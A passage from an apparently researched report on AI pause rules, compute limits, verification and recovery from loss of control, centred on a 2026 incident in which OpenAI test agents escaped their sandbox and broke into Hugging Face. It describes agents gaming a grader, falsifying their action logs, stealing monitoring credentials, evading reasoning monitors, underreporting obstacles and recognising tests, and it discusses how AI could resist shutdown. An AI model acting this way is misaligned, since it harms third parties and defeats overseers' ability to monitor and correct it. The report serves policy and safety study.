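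Without verification, a company can announce a halt and carry on, and rivals that suspect this will carry on too. If there is verification but no penalty, a company can openly break the rule and overtake those that kept it. Without a restart condition, a pause may end as soon as the company becomes impatient, or opponents may block it for fear that it will never end. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing such experiments.

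OpenAI has a small internal halting rule. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Nobody outside the company checks whether the teams follow the rule.

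### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work at least five times between July and November 2026. Each time, the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, July–August | Break-in at Hugging Face; signs that the Astra model had dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks for models nearing release; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI judged its new safeguards adequate |
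| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet | Until 1 October | OpenAI fixed flaws and blocked internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Never released | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, summer | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
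| Anthropic: start of training its next model, November | No incident; the company wanted stronger safeguards | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress |

The first of these came closest to following a written rule. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was at this level. The framework then required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

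But the framework was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, but then told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a similar break-in would stop training again.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind the company's decision that Astra was safe enough to release. Researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and set up tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This would be a large improvement only if Astra didn't realise that it was being tested, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as highly aware of evaluations, sometimes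 without mentioning this in its reasoning.

Accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production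 safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

For three weeks after the pause ended, OpenAI announced nothing that showed it was over. That did little harm because the pause was voluntary and involved only one company. If several companies had agreed to stop together, the same silence could have made them suspect one another.

*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in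 some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but outsiders can't judge because the standard GPT-6.1 failed was internal.

Anthropic said in mid-August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November it delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei concedes they will make up for some of the delay.

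These pauses weaken the claim that stopping would hurt a leading company too much. Anthropic delayed its next model the same month it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. But each pause covered only part of a company's work, and the completed ones lasted weeks, so they don't show whether a company would stay stopped for a year while a rival overtook it.

### Speed limits on self-improvement

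In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they pointed out that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to do so alone. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

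Amodei's essay that day began the sequence. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capability, with antitrust exemptions where necessary. Governments would then seek a wider agreement, particularly with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a defined level of ability, its developer could advance it further or sell it only with evidence that it was safe in specified ways.

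In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned this into principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before release, and a regulator could ban a model that proved too dangerous. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later models, and the regulator could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

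The wait would matter more as AI research accelerated. If a generation of models takes 90 days to train, a 90-day wait doubles the time between generations. If automation cut the training time to a week, a company could produce 52 generations a year without the rule, but fewer than four with it. The rule would set a minimum time for each round of improvement, which in Ord's analysis keeps the loop from running away.

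Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days per model generation. If training takes 90 days, this reduces the number of generations in a year by about 13 per cent. If training took a week, about 17 generations a year would still be possible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) calls this wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude. Over six generations, the 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas the waits Amodei himself proposes for the law would add between 360 and 540.

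A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as a significantly more powerful model. To prevent this, someone would have to measure each improvement inside the company, where the models are. This is already a practical problem, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it.

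OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei within hours. They want a limit on how far AI may surpass people, and they would raise it in tiers as safety methods improved. Before moving up a tier, a company would have to prove that it could handle the dangers of the higher tier. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing.

They would measure a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts the next piece of a text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N word fragments that actually occur, then

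perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. For example, one company's software might split a text into 250 fragments and another's into 200. If both models give the whole text the same probability and the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 13. A regulator could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character. A larger problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, while developers now gain much of a model's ability by training it on tasks after it has learned to predict. A model could therefore become much better at hacking with little change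 in its perplexity.

The memo has a trigger and a restart condition, but it remains a promise because it also leaves open who would enforce the tiers and what would happen to a company that broke them.

Chan and colleagues offer governments several measures instead of a single rule. Their first priority is to find out how far companies have automated AI research, because governments need this information to know when to act. The second is to develop ways to steer and slow an intelligence explosion. For example, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise within a given period, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs. They could also require companies to run automated research on networks with no outside connection. The third priority is to prepare society to adapt, partly by safely using AI to speed up government. Chan and colleagues set no thresholds, but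 they insist that governments prepare the measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than capability. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes banning training runs above 10^27 operations and capping the speed of a running system at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The speed cap matters because a trained system becomes more powerful when it runs faster or in more copies. He would build part of the enforcement into the chips, which would stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue.

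*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning new training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another model with that much computing, though people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

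The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that other powerful states could join later. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They would pressure non-members with sanctions and visa bans, and would directly disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The draft is least precise about this condition, because experts already disagree about what would meet it.

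### Checking that everyone has stopped

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on the inspections they would need to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, so they banned only the kinds of tests they could detect without inspections.

Large training runs resemble the tests in the air. They need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Under the draft agreement, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

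The numbers are fairly consistent with each other. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a long training run might use half of that. Sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, but about four years to reach 10^24. To train a large model secretly, a group would therefore have to hide many more chips or connect many small sites without anyone noticing.

Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. This has become harder because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, and tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips later.

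Research on better algorithms is hard to detect, like the underground tests, because a few people can do it with little equipment. But an agreement that ignored it would weaken every year. If software efficiency tripled annually, in four years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research as well, and check compliance mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks would probably catch a large programme but might miss a small team.

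### What the European Commission can already do

The European Union has been able to halt sales of general-purpose AI models since August 2026, when the Commission gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. It can also fine a company that refuses to comply.

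| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | What it stops | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Serious concern about a systemic risk, or a breach of the Act | European Commission | Sale in the EU | Developer deals with the risk |
| Amodei's proposed law | A much more powerful model, or one that reaches a set capability | Federal regulator | Use in AI research; further training or release | The wait ends, or the developer shows adequate safeguards |
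| Altman and Brockman's tiers | A set level of intelligence | Not specified | Progress to the next tier | Proof of safeguards |
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 operations, or 10^20 a second | Governments | Training or running the system | Governments agree to raise the cap |
| Draft international agreement | 10^24 operations | US–China council | Training, and some research | Superintelligence can be built safely |

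Unlike any voluntary pause in 2026, the Commission's power has a decision-maker, inspections and a penalty. Using it depends on a judgement rather than a numerical threshold, so a company could dispute the decision at length. The Commission also controls only access to the European market, so it couldn't stop a company in California from using a dangerous model to build the next one. Amodei's proposed law would therefore do more than the EU's existing one to prevent an intelligence explosion inside a company.

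### Whether rivals would carry on

A federal law would solve the problem between OpenAI and Anthropic, because both would have to obey it, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, its closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about a slowdown. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes train directly on the models' output. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of that help. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing power would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate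 it, and that delays in releasing models might not reduce it at all.

The two estimates are compatible. Chinese companies could fairly quickly reach the point where the Americans had stopped, because they would have an example to follow, but going beyond it would be slower. The comparison with cycling also assumes that the follower doesn't respond by trying harder, but the Chinese government might see a slowdown as an opportunity and spend much more on chips and research.

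A pause of a few months therefore looks feasible, but one country probably couldn't sustain one for many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so domestic rules can't be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree largely about how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to pause for much of that time without losing its lead.

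### Abuse, old thresholds and lost benefits

A government that can stop AI research can misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. That could give a small group the lead it would need to seize power. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement carries some authoritarian risk, although they think the current course carries more.

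Fixed limits on computing power make favouritism harder, because 10^24 operations is the same for every company. But they go out of date as software improves, and they may catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. Amodei would have a regulator set capability thresholds, which would go out of date more slowly but give officials more discretion. No rule avoids both problems entirely, but a law could reduce the risk of abuse by making the regulator publish its reasons and letting companies appeal to a court, as long as the halt stayed in force during the appeal.

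Delay also harms people. Amodei wrote in September that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. The size of the loss depends on what the rule stops. Under most of these proposals, scientists could still use existing models to look for drugs and would lose only the extra help a better model would have given. The draft international agreement might prolong that loss for decades, so it needs a much stronger justification than a 90-day wait does. Amodei says that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve safeguards.

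### Systems that could get around the rule

Halting rules work by threatening people and companies with losses. A fine might not deter a system far more capable than its supervisors, and the system might be able to hide the evidence that would trigger a halt. Altman and Brockman wrote in their memo that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

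Advocates of a halt can reply that the rule has to bind developers before such a system exists. People have set up every training run so far, and inspectors can find a data centre without outwitting the model inside it. This is a good reason to set the trigger well below the point where models become dangerous, and to base it on something that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as computing power, rather than on tests the model might recognise.

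The margin may already be shrinking for some triggers. Chan and colleagues note that agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions during the July break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's framework. It also recognises tests more often than its predecessor.

### The dispute in Washington and the talks with Beijing

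President Trump opposes limits and said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). According to Ya Libnan, there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company writes rules to burden its competitors. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits and assessments, but businesses with many small custom models can't.

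The criticism has some merit, since an audit costs a small company as much as a large one. A threshold that exempted small models would address much of it, but would miss dangerous ones that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic also gave its critics something to cite in October, when a bill it had been promoting in Congress leaked and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while Amodei is asking for regulation openly. A company's motive also doesn't determine whether the rule would work. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

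China was suspicious too. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported in September that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Later that month, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither arrangement limits what anyone may train. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since called for a global pact on the principle that people must always control AI, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has endorsed it. But countries could agree to that principle much more easily than to a limit on training with inspectors in each other's data centres. On 1 December, Lifland was still describing a slowdown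 deal with China as something to try for.

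## What could be done after control is lost

If prevention fails, remedies work only while people still control something the AI needs. Loss of control is partial when AI systems act against people's wishes but people could still stop them once they found out. It is complete when nobody could stop them even if everyone agreed to try. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial loss. OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits for days, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could switch them off.

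After a partial loss of control, people have to detect the problem, work out whose system is responsible, contain the system and shut it down. They then have to repair the damage and decide whether to trust the AI and its developer again.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model it had trained to be unusually persistent. Each agent worked in a sealed environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, but could download software from an internal server. The agents used flaws in that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find material about their test there. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates.

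| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the internal server, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
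| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the experimental model and its relatives |

### Detection

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. The language models it uses to sort security alerts flagged the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

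OpenAI had more warning. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the internal server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Even after the agents had taken over the server, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The monitoring tool had worked, but people misjudged what it found, which is easy to do in a hacking test because an agent that attacks a computer may seem to be doing its assigned task.

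Other companies took longer to report similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta said only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package one of the models published ran on 15 systems. The victims could do little about intrusions they hadn't noticed, so some of those breaches may have gone unrepaired for about three months.

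### Attribution

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who was running them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, which was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

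By then nine days had passed since the attack began, even though both companies were willing to share what they knew. Rival governments might not be willing to. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks that if a Chinese company's model had carried out the same attack, it would have caused an international crisis (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

The research organisation RAND rehearsed such a crisis with a mock meeting of senior American security officials. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack, and that a key need was to find out who was responsible. According to RAND's full report, they learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were behind it. A real government might act sooner, and if it blamed another country and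 retaliated, it could start a war while the agents continued to spread.

### Containment and shutdown

To contain the attack, Hugging Face first had to work out what the agents had touched, from a log of more than 17,000 events. It tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

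Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. Attackers can download the same models, so their usefulness to defenders doesn't settle whether developers should release them. Developers of commercial models could also help by approving trusted defenders in advance, so that safeguards don't block them during an emergency.

OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed. It rebuilt the internal server on 5 and 6 July and blocked the flaws it knew about, but the agents found another flaw and were back on the internet a day after testing resumed. On 19 July, agents running a different experimental model regained control of the server using keys left behind by earlier agents, which OpenAI had missed when it removed those agents' access.

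OpenAI's response that day was also slow compared with the speed of the agents. The alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine the server ran on. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later, the tests should have paused by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the alert as a sign of a serious breach.

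By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every use of the experimental model and related models, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Switching them all off took ten days, even though they were on the company's own computers and there was no sign that any of them was hiding.

### What investigators found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

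Many of the agents had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they wrongly expected the automated grader to check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. One agent coordinated much of the effort by assigning work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

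The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained false entries, all small. This is worrying because the researchers relied on those transcripts to reconstruct the attack. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the researchers say that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their editing decisions reflected a concern that other companies might stop inviting investigators.

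These limits make it harder to restore trust than to rebuild a server. METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI released Astra in September, although it belongs to the same family as one of the models that attacked the company's systems on 19 July. Their later training differed, so Astra does not necessarily share the other model's faults, but a full investigation would have been a better basis for judging this.

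### Why recovery was possible

The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code. But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to concern the hacking test, according to the account Schneier published. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes, so it could rebuild the affected machines from clean copies.

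The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers. Much of their activity stopped on 12 July because many of their runs ended, and the investigators don't know why. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their developer's computers, in networks that are difficult to contain. The July agents stored stolen data on other companies' services. A complete model would be harder to move because it needs much more storage and many specialised chips to run, but an agent that moved its model and ran it elsewhere would no longer stop when its developer ended a test.

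The agents were only trying to pass a test, which also helped responders. A system with a longer-term aim would have a reason to resist shutdown. It might use stolen monitoring credentials to silence alerts, whereas these agents only collected the credentials. It might also falsify far more than 7 per cent of its records.

Finally, Hugging Face had its own AI tools and was independent of OpenAI. That protection would be weaker if most defenders used models from the same developer, because they might then ask a misaligned system to investigate itself.

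Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. OpenAI had another, smaller incident within weeks, so the July incident was not literally the last. Each warning was useful only because people could still recover from the failure that caused it.

### The argument from checkpoints

Many people doubt that partial loss of control could become complete, because they think humans would have several chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker put this argument briefly, writing that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is simple: "don't build one."

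*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full the argument that people can prevent the catastrophe because they can intervene at any of several checkpoints. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off.

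If the five checkpoints were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the threat, the chance of it getting past them all would be 0.5 to the power of 5, or about 3 per cent. But the last four all come after someone has built the system, and they might all fail together because it can outwit the people in charge. They would then amount to a single checkpoint, and the threat would have a 25 per cent chance of getting past both that and the first.

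Swoboda and colleagues consider the later checkpoints unreliable for roughly this reason. A superintelligence could earn money in financial markets or persuade people to help, so it might not need anyone to give it resources. It might break into military systems. It could also prepare for a shutdown by copying itself to many places, or by becoming so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause a disaster.

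This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning, would by definition be good at getting past checkpoints that depend on outwitting it. But it might still need people to run power stations and make chips. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for this reason. That would protect people from early extinction but not from disempowerment.

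In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, relied on the last checkpoint when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed that people would then turn the computers off. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's staff did notice, but they let the test continue because they didn't think they needed to stop it, though they could easily have done so. Schmidt has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of misuse.

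Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no leading company joined. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop part of their work, but only briefly.

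The checkpoint argument is strongest for systems more capable than those of July but still far from superintelligent. People could plausibly notice and stop such systems several times if they treated each incident as a reason to look for the next one.

### Why a shutdown might fail

According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano explained in his second Hinton lecture why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. If AI systems had the advantages he expects in hacking and persuasion, they could interfere with both the decision to shut them down and the shutdown itself.

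Another difficulty is that a rogue system could be running in many places. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and Vox points out that a rogue system could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Stopping every copy might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. But few computers can run a large model well, and those computers use a lot of electricity. A government that knew which data centres had the specialised chips could cut off those data centres and leave most of the internet working. The monitored facilities in the draft international agreement would make this much easier, but a government would have to set them up before control was lost.

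Someone would also have to accept the disruption from a shutdown. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. If hospitals and airlines relied on the same AI model, turning it off could cause similar trouble, and officials might wait for better evidence while the system spread. Christiano therefore wants to slow development now, until people have the security and institutions to stop it when they need to.

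### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a preliminary assessment for RAND, examines what a government could do against a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. It considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none was reliable and each could cause severe damage.

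A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage power lines and electronics over a wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific damaged satellites and put out streetlights in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away. To reach an AI that had spread worldwide, a government would have to set off many such weapons over many countries, some of which might think they were under nuclear attack. Losing electricity for months would stop water pumps and hospitals. A shielded data centre with its own generators might outlast the towns around it, so the attack could kill many people without stopping the AI.

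An internet shutdown would do less lasting damage, because people could reconnect the networks afterwards. But tens of thousands of organisations run those networks, and no single switch controls them all. When the network of the Canadian company Rogers failed in July 2022, millions of people lost service, debit payments stopped working and some people couldn't call emergency services. A worldwide shutdown would multiply that harm and cut off the people coordinating the response. Copies of the AI could keep running inside their data centres, though they could no longer communicate or spread over the internet.

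The third option is to release specialised AI that finds and removes the rogue system. Welchia, a self-spreading program released in 2003, removed a similar program called Blaster and repaired the flaw Blaster had used, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself. An AI built for this purpose would also have to enter other people's computers, and it might need to be nearly as capable as the rogue system to defeat it. If it were also misaligned, people would face two uncontrolled systems.

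These are poor choices because they all start too late. A government would do better to prepare more precise measures, such as ways to disconnect particular data centres, while it can still test them.

### Preparing to recover

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and wiped nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived because a power cut had taken Maersk's office in Ghana offline. The company used that copy to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while staff handled much of the shipping by hand.

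Maersk survived partly by luck, but other organisations can plan to survive by keeping some backups permanently disconnected and spreading important equipment across several places. The backups would have to predate the intrusion, since a recent copy might contain whatever the agents had left behind. Manual controls also help. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand.

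Staff also need to practise, because even a good plan can fail if they have never used it. Exercises like RAND's can show in advance who has the authority to disconnect a data centre and how officials would communicate if they couldn't trust their usual channels.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues more broadly for resilience. Infrastructure that could withstand a hostile superintelligence would also withstand an obedient one used by a rogue state or an ambitious company, so defenders wouldn't have to know in advance which of these would attack. But this would be difficult, because a defender has to protect every hospital and power station, while a superintelligent attacker needs to find only a few weaknesses that nobody else has noticed.

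*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a less demanding aim for the United States, which is to avoid strategic disaster and keep its long-term options open however quickly AI develops. The strategy includes making the AI industry more resilient and preparing for rivals with AI-enabled weapons. It doesn't try to slow AI, so it would leave less time to build these defences than a strategy that did.

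Resilience helps more with irreversible collapse than with the other two bad endpoints. Survivors would need spare equipment, seeds, records and people who know how to run a water supply without computers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technology, as long as people keep or can restore enough capacity for a viable future. Preserving that capacity, or the means to restore it, is more achievable than protecting everything.

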